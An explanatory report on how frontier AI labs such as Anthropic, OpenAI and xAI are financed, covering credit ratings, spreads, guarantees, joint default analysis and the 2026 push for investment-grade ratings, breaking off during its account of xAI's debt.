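# What frontier AI labs pay for capital, and how investor and state backing changes their financing and incentives

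## How AI labs raise money and who can stand behind them

Frontier AI labs train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Frontier labs need huge numbers of specialised chips, plus buildings and electricity to run them, and must commit to paying for much of this years before it brings in revenue. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending commitments were about $900 billion, nearly all for data centres, electricity and computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Until revenue catches up, outside investors and lenders must cover the gap. What they charge depends partly on the lab and partly on who else would pay if the lab could not.

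### Equity and debt

A company can raise money by selling shares in itself (equity) or by borrowing (debt). Shareholders have no promise of repayment, but they own part of the company and gain if its value rises. Lenders are owed interest and repayment on a fixed schedule and are paid before shareholders if the company fails, but they earn nothing extra if it does well.

A lab can therefore be worth a trillion dollars on the stock market and still be a doubtful borrower. A hypothetical lab might have a one-in-five chance of becoming ten times as valuable within a year and a four-in-five chance of ending up worthless. Someone who buys $100 of its shares can expect $200 on average. Someone who lends it $100 at 8% gets $108 back one time in five, an average of $21.60. Real labs are not such extreme gambles, but share investors can still pay a high premium for future growth, while bond investors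 look at the cash available to service the debt and the risk of default (鲍, 2026, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*).

### The cost of capital

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding a company. Analysts usually calculate it as a weighted average, known as the WACC:

$$\text{WACC} = \frac{E}{D+E}\,r_E + \frac{D}{D+E}\,r_D\,(1-t)$$

*E* is the market value of the company's shares and *D* is the value of its debt. *r<sub>E</sub>* is the return that shareholders require, *r<sub>D</sub>* is the interest rate that lenders require, and *t* is the tax rate. The formula includes *t* because companies can deduct interest from taxable profit. A lab that is losing money has no profit to deduct interest from, so *t* is close to zero for now.

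Take an imaginary loss-making lab with $80 billion of equity and $20 billion of debt, whose shareholders want 12% a year. Say it borrows at 8.2%, about the average yield on risky US corporate bonds on 20 October 2026 in EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). Its cost of capital is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8.2% = 11.24%. Now a backer steps in, and the lab can borrow at 5.9%, the same day's average for safer companies. The cost of capital drops to 10.78%. On $100 billion that saves $460 million a year, all of it on the debt. With only $5 billion of debt the saving would have been $115 million. (The lab can't just borrow its way to a low number, though. More debt leaves shareholders carrying more of the risk, and *r<sub>E</sub>* goes up.)

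Analysts have to estimate *r<sub>E</sub>*, and their estimates depend on judgement. *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (Damodaran, 2026) used a cost of capital of 8.37% for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had by then absorbed xAI. Damodaran had used 8.02% a few weeks earlier, but raised it because the yield on US government bonds (Treasuries) had risen from 4.20% to 4.56%. The new figure is close to the median for all US companies, which is generous for a firm that lost about $5 billion in 2025. Ten-year Treasuries yielded about 5.08% in early December, according to the German market report *US-Hochzinsanleihen* (2026), so the same method would give a higher figure today.

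Interest rates on debt are much easier to observe. That is why most of the hard evidence about backing comes from loans and bonds.

### Credit spreads and ratings

A credit spread is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, usually the yield on Treasuries of similar maturity. Traders quote it in percentage points or basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. One percentage point on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year. The spread, unlike the full interest rate, excludes rate changes that affect all borrowers equally.

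Spreads still change with investor sentiment. *US-Hochzinsanleihen* puts the average spread on risky US corporate bonds at 2.60 percentage points in late August 2026 and 3.60 on 30 November. CME Group's *Could Equities Shakeout Widen Remarkably Narrow Credit Spreads?* reports that the average was 6 to 10 points during the technology bust of 2001–02 and nearly 20 in the global financial crisis. A lab may therefore borrow more cheaply than it did last year without any help from its backers, so it is more useful to compare its spread with those of similar borrowers on the same day.

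Borrowers are "similar" if they have similar credit ratings. Agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch publish these ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. S&P's ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, with plus and minus signs dividing most letters into finer steps called notches. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 at Moody's) is investment grade. BB+ and below is speculative grade, or junk.

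The spreads in the table below are long-term averages from YCharts' *US Corporate A Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) and the same site's pages for BBB, BB, B and CCC or below. "Option-adjusted" means the spreads exclude the effect of any right to repay early. The last column comes from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and is relevant to who can buy junk.

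| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Grade | Average spread, in points | Life insurers' capital charge before the 2021 reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ to A- | A1 to A3 | Investment | 1.24 | 0.39% |
| BBB+ to BBB- | Baa1 to Baa3 | Investment | 1.90 | 1.26% |
| BB+ to BB- | Ba1 to Ba3 | Speculative | 3.42 | 4.46% |
| B+ to B- | B1 to B3 | Speculative | 5.20 | 9.70% |
| CCC+ and below | Caa1 and below | Speculative | 11.08 | 22.31% to 30% |

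### Why the line at BBB- matters

Default risk does not jump at BB+, the highest speculative-grade rating. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024. Of the defaulters rated at the start of that year, all but one were speculative grade, but 91.7% had fallen to CCC+ or lower before they defaulted. Losing investment grade can also add little to borrowing costs. In July 2024, S&P Global Ratings put the cost of dropping from BBB- to BB+ at 34 basis points, down from 54 a year earlier.

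Crossing the line into junk does change who can buy a company's bonds. Hindustan Times noted that rules often bar pension funds and insurers from buying junk. American life insurers, who own roughly 30% of all US corporate bonds, are somewhat less restricted, and much of the pressure on them comes from capital requirements. Regulators make an insurer hold some of its own money against each bond, and more against a riskier one. Under the schedule in force until 2021, an insurer had to hold $1.26 million of capital, before adjustments, against $100 million of BBB bonds and $4.46 million against $100 million of BB bonds. The reform replaced six broad risk categories with twenty narrower ones, but junk bonds still require more capital.

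The investment-grade line is also less strict than it looks, because insurers can use confidential "private letter" ratings, which come mostly from smaller agencies. Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter and found that the privately rated ones got capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. Within a given rating, privately rated bonds also yielded about 0.95 of a percentage point more, which suggests that buyers knew they were riskier. An investment-grade rating on a privately arranged chip financing therefore deserves some caution.

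Investment-grade borrowers also have a much larger market to draw on. NDTV Profit, relaying The Wall Street Journal, put the investment-grade market at $8.6 trillion and the US junk market at about $1.7 trillion. The combined $10.3 trillion is of the same order of magnitude as the $11.7 trillion of US corporate bonds that the industry body SIFMA counted in early 2026, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026), though that total can't confirm the split. The $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips that Broadcom announced in October 2026 equals 0.7% of the investment-grade market and 3.7% of the junk market. For borrowing this large, access to the bigger market may be worth more than the 34 basis points. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that bankers for both companies have been pressing for investment-grade ratings.

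A company with a good rating can still pay something close to a junk spread, as Oracle did in November 2026. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, is rated BBB- by S&P and somewhat higher by Moody's and Fitch. It paid 240 to 335 basis points over Treasuries, according to another German market report, *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) put the average for BBB companies at 99 basis points in early September. Differences in maturity may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

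### The forms of funding that labs use

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and the filing has an example of almost every form.

**Share sales** are the simplest way to raise money. Labs sold shares privately for years. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement alongside it raised another $26 billion. Labs never have to repay this money, but each new share dilutes the existing owners' stakes. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) gives this dilution as a main reason labs have turned to debt.

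**Convertible notes** are debt that the holder can swap for shares instead of taking cash. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in this form at the end of June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), and had the option to issue $77 billion more to Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

**Bank credit lines** let a company borrow money when it needs it, up to a limit. Anthropic has a five-year line of $15 billion. Its interest rate depends on its credit rating, ranging from 0.75 percentage points above the benchmark at A to 1.25 points above at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the full amount, it would pay $75 million more in interest a year at BBB- than at A.

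**Chip leases** go through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for the deal. The vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the lab, and the rent repays the lenders. Senior lenders are repaid first. Junior lenders get what remains, so they charge more. Junior debt from Anthropic's financings has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times. If the lab stops paying, the lenders can seize the chips, but used chips may sell for little by then. A supplier can cover that risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the shortfall if the chips are worth less than an agreed minimum.

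**Purchase commitments** are promises to buy or lease computing capacity in the future. Most do not count as debt. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. Of its roughly $900 billion in total commitments, nearly $70 billion falls due within twelve months, about what the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. S&P Global describes such obligations as "shadow balance sheets". They look a lot like debt to a lender, because the company must pay even if it has too few customers. A supplier might agree to renegotiate, which bondholders seldom do willingly, but the supplier then bears the loss. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracts, and S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" when it cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, as The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key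 credit risk" for Oracle* reported.

### Four kinds of backing

Lenders first assess a lab's standalone credit quality, meaning how likely it is to pay its debts without outside help. They then consider who might help it pay.

A **parent company** gives the lab cash from its other businesses and the use of its borrowing power, and takes control and the profits in return. Large technology groups can provide money very cheaply. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) reports that most of the biggest cloud companies have credit ratings between A and AA, and that Meta sold a 30-year bond in October 2025 at 98 basis points over Treasuries. SpaceX, now xAI's parent, got ratings from BBB to BBB+ (or the Moody's equivalent) in June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. Ownership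 alone doesn't oblige a parent to pay a subsidiary's debts, so lenders who want the parent's backing need a signed guarantee.

A **supplier or strategic investor** invests in a lab or guarantees the lab's leases, and usually wants the lab to buy its chips or cloud services. Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy about $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money can come back to it as sales. The deals also make each company's finances depend on the other's, so the backer may be weakest when the lab needs it.

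An **explicit state role** means a government openly buys shares or provides loans, subsidies or guarantees. In return, it may ask for a stake, a say in decisions, or domestic investment. The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. A state can also invest without promising a rescue. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, but buying those shares did not commit Singapore to paying Anthropic's creditors.

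An **implicit guarantee** is only a belief among investors that a government or owner would rescue a borrower. The supposed backer gives nothing in advance and receives nothing for it, though it can set harsh terms if it does rescue the borrower. Lenders who believe in the guarantee accept a lower spread. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't appear on a balance sheet, so analysts have to infer it from ratings and prices.

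Backing can lower the interest rate a lab pays, or it can bring in lenders who would otherwise have stayed away. For companies that need tens of billions at a time, the second effect could easily be larger.

Backing may also change how the lab behaves. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because another party will bear part of the loss. A lab with a rich backer might sign bigger chip contracts than it would alone, or it might feel less pressure to rush out a product before the next funding round. The effect on spending to test models and keep them under control is just as hard to predict, because cheaper capital could fund more of that safety work or go entirely into a larger model.

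## How analysts measure the value of outside support

Analysts have three main ways to estimate the value of backing. Rating agencies first rate a company as if nobody would rescue it, then add notches for the help they expect. Option-pricing models give the dollar value of a guarantee. If a borrower has both guaranteed and unguaranteed debt, analysts can also compare the yields. These methods sometimes give different answers because a rating mostly reflects how likely a default is, an option price also reflects how much lenders would lose in one, and a yield reflects everything investors care about at the time.

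### Standalone credit quality

S&P calls its standalone assessment a stand-alone credit profile. Standard & Poor's *Stand-Alone Credit Profiles* (2010) explains that the agency writes these profiles in lower case, so a company can have a profile of bb and a final rating of BBB-. Moody's calls its version a baseline credit assessment, and Fitch uses almost the same name as S&P.

S&P builds the profile in stages, as Burgos (2025) explained in *Direct Testimony of Julissa Burgos*, given to Kentucky's utility regulator on behalf of two power companies. S&P first combines the risks of a company's country, industry and competitive position into a business risk profile. It combines this with a financial risk profile, based on the company's balance sheet and its cash flow relative to what it owes, to get a starting rating called the anchor. Under S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024),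 analysts then move the anchor up or down for diversification, capital structure, financial policy, liquidity, and management and governance. Finally, they compare the company with similar ones and can move the result one more notch.

S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Nonfinancial Corporate Entities* (2019) lists two core ratios, funds from operations to debt and debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). Both are awkward for labs. The Kentucky companies aim for an A rating from Moody's, which Burgos says is consistent with operating cash flow of 21 to 23% of debt. A lab with $50 billion of debt would need about $11 billion of operating cash flow a year to match that. It would still lack a regulator that lets it recover its costs from customers. S&P may also lower the financial score of a company in a volatile business.

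A standalone assessment already includes some of the help a backer provides. Moody's *Government-Related Issuers Methodology* (2020) separates ordinary support from extraordinary support. Ordinary support is routine help, such as subsidies and long-term contracts, and Moody's includes it in the baseline assessment. Extraordinary support is help outside the normal course of business that prevents a default, and only this kind earns uplift. By the same logic, discounted chips from an investor or a long contract from a government already improve a lab's standalone credit quality, so the uplift alone understates what its backers contribute.

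### Notches for government support

The rating agencies differ on which companies count as close to a government. S&P Global includes any company that could get extraordinary government support under stress, even if the state owns no shares in it. It also includes companies that a government controls and might harm when it is in trouble itself, for instance by taking their cash. Moody's generally looks for a state holding of at least 20%, a special charter or a public policy mandate. The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel would not meet Moody's test by itself.

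S&P then grades the company's role, meaning how much the government needs what the company does. It also grades the link between them, which covers ownership, control and the government's record of stepping in. A matrix turns the two grades into one of seven likelihoods of support, from "low" to "almost certain". A company with a critical role and an integral link gets "almost certain", and one with a limited role and a limited link gets "low".

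Another table combines that likelihood with the standalone profile and the government's own rating. S&P Global Ratings' *The Potential Rating Impact of a Conservatorship Exit* (2025) shows this table for a government rated AA+, which is S&P's rating for the United States. A company with a standalone profile of aa is rated AA+ if the likelihood of support is at least "very high", and AA if it is "high" or lower. S&P considers support for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac almost certain, so it gives their senior debt the same rating as the US government's. It treats New Zealand's public housing agency the same way in S&P Global Ratings' *Kainga Ora Homes and Communities Ratings Affirmed; Outlook Stable* (2025), and warns that it may cut the rating if the agency's role or its link to the government weakens.

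A company can lose uplift without any change in its own finances. In December 2015 S&P lowered its ratings on the holding companies of the eight largest, most interconnected US banks by one notch each, removing the uplift for government support. *U.S. Global Systemically Important Bank Holding Companies Downgraded* (2015) explains that S&P now considered a rescue "uncertain" because US authorities had made progress on a plan for winding up a failing bank.

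Fitch scores government support for a company out of 60 points. Some points reflect the government's responsibility to support the company, which Fitch judges by the government's oversight and by precedents of support. The rest reflect the government's incentive to provide support, which Fitch judges by how a default would affect public policy and other state borrowers. The final rating depends on the score and on how far the company's standalone credit profile is below the government's rating.

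Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Affirms Notting Hill Genesis* (2025) gives a London housing association a score of 20. A month later, Fitch Ratings (2025) gave the French postal group La Poste a score of 35. In December, Fitch Ratings (2025) reported the same score for Kazakhstan's national railway, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy.

| Company | Government's rating | Standalone profile | Support score | Final rating | Uplift in notches |
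|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Genesis | AA- | bbb+ | 20 | A- | 1 |
| La Poste | A+ | bbb+ | 35 | A+ | 3 |
| Kazakhstan Temir Zholy | BBB | bb- | 35 | BBB- | 3 |

The British housing association and La Poste, the French post office, have the same standalone profile. Fitch rates La Poste two notches higher, even though Britain has a better rating than France, because it thinks France is more likely to step in. Government support lifts the Kazakh railway's rating from junk to investment grade. At the long-run average spreads for US companies, moving from BB to BBB saves about 1.5 percentage points in annual interest, or $150 million a year on $10 billion of debt.

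State ownership does not by itself raise a company's credit rating. Finland owns 51.3% of the energy company Fortum, but Fitch Ratings (2025) gave Fortum no rating uplift for state support, partly because it did not consider the precedents of support strong. A lab would probably get a similar assessment if a government bought a minority stake in it but had never bailed out a technology company.

Investors usually have to work out the uplift from documents like these. In June 2026, Moody's proposed publishing an extra rating for banks that excludes government support. In one hypothetical example, a bank gets a two-notch uplift from its government, while the extra rating stays at Baa1. Anyone could then find the government's contribution by comparing the two ratings.

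### Notches for a parent's support

A lab inside a larger company raises a similar question about its owner. S&P first rates the whole group, then sorts each subsidiary into one of five classes according to how much the group needs it. Suppose a group has a credit profile of bbb+ and owns a lab whose own profile is b:

| S&P's class | Rule | The lab's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Same as the group | BBB+ |
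| Highly strategic | One notch below the group | BBB |
| Strategically important | Up to three notches above standalone | BB |
| Moderately strategic | One notch above standalone | B+ |
| Nonstrategic | Standalone | B |

The choice of class can change the rating by up to seven notches here, and it depends on a judgement about what the parent would do in a crisis that hasn't happened. S&P acknowledged this problem in remarks about insurers that Insurance Journal (2005) published. S&P observed that it is easy to insist every part of a group is core while business is good, and doubted whether a remote, fairly risky subsidiary could ever truly be core. A lab that burns cash inside a profitable group is a reasonable modern example of a risky subsidiary, though hardly a remote one if the group has staked its future on AI.

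A parent company can also lower a subsidiary's rating. S&P normally won't rate a subsidiary above its group, since a struggling parent might take the subsidiary's money. S&P Global Ratings' *A Closer Look At Insulated Entities In Financial Services* (2023) describes an exception for subsidiaries with enough protection from the parent, which can be rated one to three notches above the group.

### Joint default

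Moody's assigns probabilities to these judgements. Its method, joint default analysis, starts from the fact that lenders to a supported company lose money only if the company fails and the supporter also doesn't pay.

A lab might have a 10% chance of default over some period, and a supporter that is certain to pay as long as it is solvent. If the supporter fails in 1% of the cases where the lab fails, lenders face a 10% × 1% = 0.1% chance of default. If the supporter sells mainly to labs like this one, it might instead fail in 20% of those cases, and lenders would face a 2% chance of default, twenty times as high.

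Those figures assume that the supporter will certainly offer help. If the chance is only 50%, then half the time lenders are left with the lab's full 10%:

- With the independent supporter, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%.
- With the supporter that sells to labs, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

So a firm promise from a shaky supporter (2%) beats a coin-flip promise from a solid one (5.05%).

The general version in Moody's methodology has two formulas. *L* is a default by the weaker company and *H* a default by its stronger supporter:

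$$P(L \text{ and } H) = W\,P(H) + (1-W)\,P(L)\,P(H)$$

$$P(\text{default despite support}) = (1-S)\,P(L) + S\,P(L \text{ and } H)$$

*S* is the probability that the supporter offers help. *W* is a weight for how closely the two defaults are linked. At *W* = 0 they are independent. At *W* = 1 the weaker company always fails when the supporter does, and lenders face the supporter's own default risk. Moody's sets *W* at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. For a lab with a 10% chance of default and a supporter with a 1% chance, the results are:

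| *W* | Support certain | 90% chance of support | 50% chance of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37% | 1.33% | 5.19% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 1.50% | 5.28% |
| 70% | 0.73% | 1.66% | 5.37% |
| 90% | 0.91% | 1.82% | 5.46% |

Going from the top row to the bottom adds about half a percentage point, while a 10% chance that help won't come adds nearly a full point. Moody's gives a starker example, in which a company's standalone credit quality is Caa1, deep junk, and the government is rated A1. The company can match the government's rating only if support is certain. Its rating drops to A2 if the probability of support is 99.5%, to A3 at 99%, and to Baa1 at 98%. This is the main reason a signed guarantee is worth so much more than even a strong belief that help will come.

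Moody's estimates *S* by averaging scores for six factors: guarantees, the size of the state's holding, legal barriers to support, the government's habit of intervening, the political cost of a default, and the company's economic importance. In its worked example, a water company has a baseline of ba1, the top junk rating, and its government is rated Baa1. The government owns the whole company, appoints nine of its twelve directors and has publicly promised to help. Moody's puts *S* above 90% and arrives at a range of Baa2 to Baa1, two or three notches above the baseline.

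(The choice of method matters too. When Moody's first introduced joint default analysis, Euromoney's *Debt* reported, government-related companies got a substantial lift in their ratings. The governments behind them had promised nothing new. Moody's has kept adjusting its rules, and Moody's *Impact of Sovereign Credit Quality on Issuer Ratings* (2026) includes clarifications on how it evaluates these companies.)

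Two of Moody's warnings apply directly to labs. The first is that a company's economic importance may not protect its lenders, because a company can often keep operating through a bankruptcy. The US government might decide to keep a lab's models and data centres running but still let its bondholders take a loss. It would have more reason to pay them if they could seize assets it considers strategic. The second warning is that a government facing many troubled companies may rescue a few and let the rest fail. That would be most likely in a general crisis, when a lab would also be most likely to need help.

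Moody's wrote the method for governments, whose finances are usually much bigger than those of the companies they support. But when a chip or cloud supplier guarantees a lab whose orders it depends on, the guarantee makes the supplier itself more likely to fail, so analysts can't simply look up a fixed value for *P(H)*. Suppliers may also run short of cash at the same time. According to Channelwise, S&P expected in September 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Several of those companies can borrow easily and are in no danger of default. Still, the risks of a lab and its suppliers failing are probably not independent.

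### A guarantee as an option

A guarantor that wants to charge for its promise needs a price, which a letter rating doesn't provide. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Merton showed how to calculate one using option theory. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market price falls below that level. A loan guarantee is a put option on the borrower's assets, with the debt as the fixed price. If a company owes 100 and its assets turn out to be worth 70, the guarantor pays 30. If the assets are worth 120, the guarantor pays nothing.

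With the standard option formula, the guarantee is worth

$$G = D e^{-rT} N(-d_2) - V N(-d_1)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(V/D) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

*V* is the value of the company's assets today, *D* is the debt due in *T* years, *r* is the risk-free interest rate and *σ* is the volatility of the assets, or how widely their value swings in a year. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts *d<sub>1</sub>* and *d<sub>2</sub>* into probabilities. The first term is the present value of what the guarantor pays out if the assets are worth less than the debt. The second is the value of the assets that remain in those cases.

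If assets are 150, debt of 100 is due in five years, the risk-free rate is 4% and volatility is 40%, then *d<sub>1</sub>* is 1.124, *d<sub>2</sub>* is 0.230 and the guarantee is worth about 13.9. The same debt would be worth about 82 today if it were risk-free, so without the guarantee it is worth about 68. Lenders would want a yield of 7.7%, or 3.7 points over the risk-free rate, so a guarantor that charged that spread each year would roughly break even.

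At 60% volatility, all else equal, the guarantee is worth about 28.4, and lenders without it would want 12.5%. That higher rate normally discourages a company from taking the riskier path. If a backer guarantees the debt for free, the company borrows at 4% whether or not it takes more risk. The shareholders keep the gains from a bigger gamble, and the backer absorbs an extra 14.5 of expected cost. A fixed fee of 3.7 points doesn't solve this if the company can raise its risk after signing. Real companies may not respond this way, and the report covers the evidence from banks and state-owned firms later.

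The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as debt. Suppose the same company has promised another 50 in leases and chip purchases that don't appear on its balance sheet. With *D* at 150 and volatility at 40%, a guarantee covering both the debt and these commitments would be worth about 34.6, or two and a half times the first figure. *AI Credit*, by KBRA, the rating agency that gave Anthropic a BB+, calls the growth of such commitments an increasingly important credit consideration for the big technology companies. The labs have plenty of them too.

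A residual value guarantee on chips is also a put option, but it covers only the chips, and its fixed price is the agreed minimum value. The guarantee costs the supplier more when the future resale price of the chips is more uncertain. Nobody can predict with much confidence what a used AI chip will sell for in a few years, because new generations keep arriving.

The arithmetic is much more precise than the inputs, because nobody can observe the value or volatility of a lab's assets. For a listed company, analysts can estimate both from the share price and its volatility, but Anthropic has been trading only since 19 November, and a few weeks of unusually rough trading is a poor sample. For a private lab, they have to use the volatility of similar companies, and there aren't many. The model also assumes that asset values change smoothly, while a lab could lose much of its value overnight if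 a competitor released a far better model. It also assumes that the guarantor always pays. If the guarantor fails in 20% of the cases where the company does, the 13.9 drops to about 11, and lower still if those are the cases with the biggest losses.

### Comparing yields

The most direct approach is to compare what lenders charge with and without a guarantee. Ideally, the same borrower would have two bonds trading on the same day with the same maturity, collateral and repayment priority, but only one would be guaranteed. The difference in their yields would be the value of the guarantee to lenders.

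Real pairs of guaranteed and unguaranteed debt are harder to compare, and few are available. One comes from the $35 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, which Apollo Global Management led. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports an interest rate of 5.75% on the senior debt, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which has no guarantee. The gap of 2.75 percentage points would be worth about $840 million a year on the roughly $30.6 billion of senior debt.

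Much of that gap could come from the order of repayment rather than from Broadcom's backing. The junior lenders get paid last, so they would want a higher rate than the senior lenders in any case. If the deal went wrong and lenders recovered 90% of the $35 billion, the senior lenders would get all their money back even without a guarantee, while the junior lenders would get about a fifth of theirs.

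Collateral has a similar effect. Moody's rates the two Kentucky utilities A3, but it rates their mortgage bonds, which have a claim on specific assets, two notches higher at A1. S&P's gap is one notch. Nobody guarantees either the mortgage bonds or the utilities' ordinary debt, so an analyst who attributed the difference between them to outside backing would be mistaking the effect of collateral for support.

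Differences in maturity and date are easier to adjust for. Lenders usually want higher yields on longer loans, and analysts can remove part of that difference by comparing spreads instead of full yields. The dates still have to match, because an analyst who compared a guaranteed bond from August 2026 with an unguaranteed one from November could mistake that autumn's rise in junk spreads for the value of the guarantee.

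The gap can also understate the total value of backing. Junior lenders may believe that Broadcom or Google would rather rescue Anthropic than lose it as a customer, in which case the 8.5% already reflects some implicit support. The junior slice was small, and selling $35 billion of unguaranteed debt from a company without an investment-grade rating might have required a much higher rate, or been impossible. If it was impossible, there is no unguaranteed yield to compare with, and the method can't measure what may be the guarantee's biggest benefit, which is making the borrowing possible.

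### The dispute over investment-grade ratings

In September 2026 bankers tried to improve the labs' position at the first step, the standalone assessment. The Financial Times reported on 8 September that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had spent weeks meeting the rating agencies on behalf of Anthropic and OpenAI. The banks wanted investment-grade ratings for both companies right after their listings, according to 최's *돈 들어오니 '투자' 등급 달라…앤스로픽·오픈AI 주관사, 신평사 설득전*. They argued that the share sales would bring in enormous amounts of cash and strengthen the companies' balance sheets. They also pointed to revenue growth and strong demand, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*.

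This argument has some merit, because companies default when they run out of money, and a lab with a huge cash pile is unlikely to do that soon. Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights thought that fast-growing revenue could help justify an investment-grade rating for Anthropic if its listing raised about $100 billion. SpaceX had set a precedent in June by winning investment-grade ratings while losing money. Bond investors have also misjudged technology companies before. Hindustan Times, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that they were similarly sceptical of Tesla in 2018, shortly before its earnings took off.

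The critics' main objection, made in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, is that AI companies have little free cash flow to repay lenders. SpaceX had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities, plus other businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend on persuading customers to pay more for their models while cheaper Chinese competitors catch up. GlobalCapital expected heavy pressure on the agencies to replace cash flow and debt ratios with new measures that make the labs look more creditworthy. It compared this to the years before 2008, when agencies gave top ratings to securities built from bad mortgages, and said that this time the agencies have been warned.

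Analysts at the agencies were cautious too. According to 最, one senior credit analyst said both labs still looked highly speculative and were losing money. The labs had also disclosed little financial information and relied on optimistic measures such as annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, according to am730's *Anthropic及OpenAI投行顧問據報遊說評級機構 冀上市後獲「投資級」評級*. 最 noted that Meta, Netflix and Tesla took more than ten years after their listings to earn high ratings.

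Rating agencies also have difficulty treating the labs consistently with other companies. Oracle made more than $20 billion of operating profit in the year to May 2026, at a margin above 30%, and S&P still cut it to BBB- because of its debts, leases and negative free cash flow. 鲍 pointed out that the labs were asking to start at the rating Oracle had fallen to. An agency could defend giving both the same rating, since Oracle's debts are large and the labs receive more cash from shareholders. It would be hard to defend downgrading Oracle because of its cash flow and then disregarding cash flow when rating its biggest customer.

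Events so far have supported the critics' view. At the end of October the investment firm Blackstone, which had expected Anthropic to be rated investment grade, told investors that the company could get a junk rating, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). By late November bond managers expected Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate Anthropic one or two notches below investment grade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC on listing day that the company hoped to be investment grade "at some point in the future", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*.

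Anthropic's figures show why both sides could be confident. The company had $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June and raised about $107 billion more in November. Together, these sums are about three times the commitments that fall due within a year, so the banks were right that near-term default was unlikely. But they cover only about half of the $447.5 billion due through 2030, and the rest has to come from customers or more fundraising. An agency rating a ten-year bond has to judge whether it will, and the listing did little to settle that question.

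Ratings also matter to the labs' backers. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and that support ends once OpenAI gets a suitable rating, according to 최. The parties it protects would then rely on OpenAI alone. If the agencies had rated OpenAI too highly, those parties would already have lost the guarantee when the mistake emerged.

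## xAI before and after it became part of SpaceX

xAI borrowed in its own name in 2025. By the following summer SpaceX had bought it, paid off its lenders and sold bonds of its own at far lower interest rates. The case is useful because lenders priced the same AI business with and without a richer company attached, which never happens at a lab that has always been inside a large group. But the merger wasn't the only thing that changed that year.

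### Borrowing alone

Most of the debt came from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter and had little to do with AI. The deal left Twitter with about $12.5 billion of borrowing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. The banks that lent the money could not sell the loans to investors until 2025. In March of that year, xAI bought the company, by then called X, for $33 billion in shares.

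xAI borrowed another $5 billion that June. Of this, $3 billion was in secured notes due in 2030 at a fixed 12.5%, as Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* records. "Secured" means that the lenders had a claim on specific assets if xAI failed to pay. The floating-rate loans cost 7 percentage points over the benchmark, which is between the long-run average spreads for companies rated B and CCC. Even so, The Next Web described demand as modest by junk-market standards.

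Lenders had reasons to be wary. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus shows that the AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $1.6 billion in 2024 and $6.4 billion in 2025. Its capital spending rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion over the same period. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had little revenue compared with SpaceX and got much of it from Musk's other companies.

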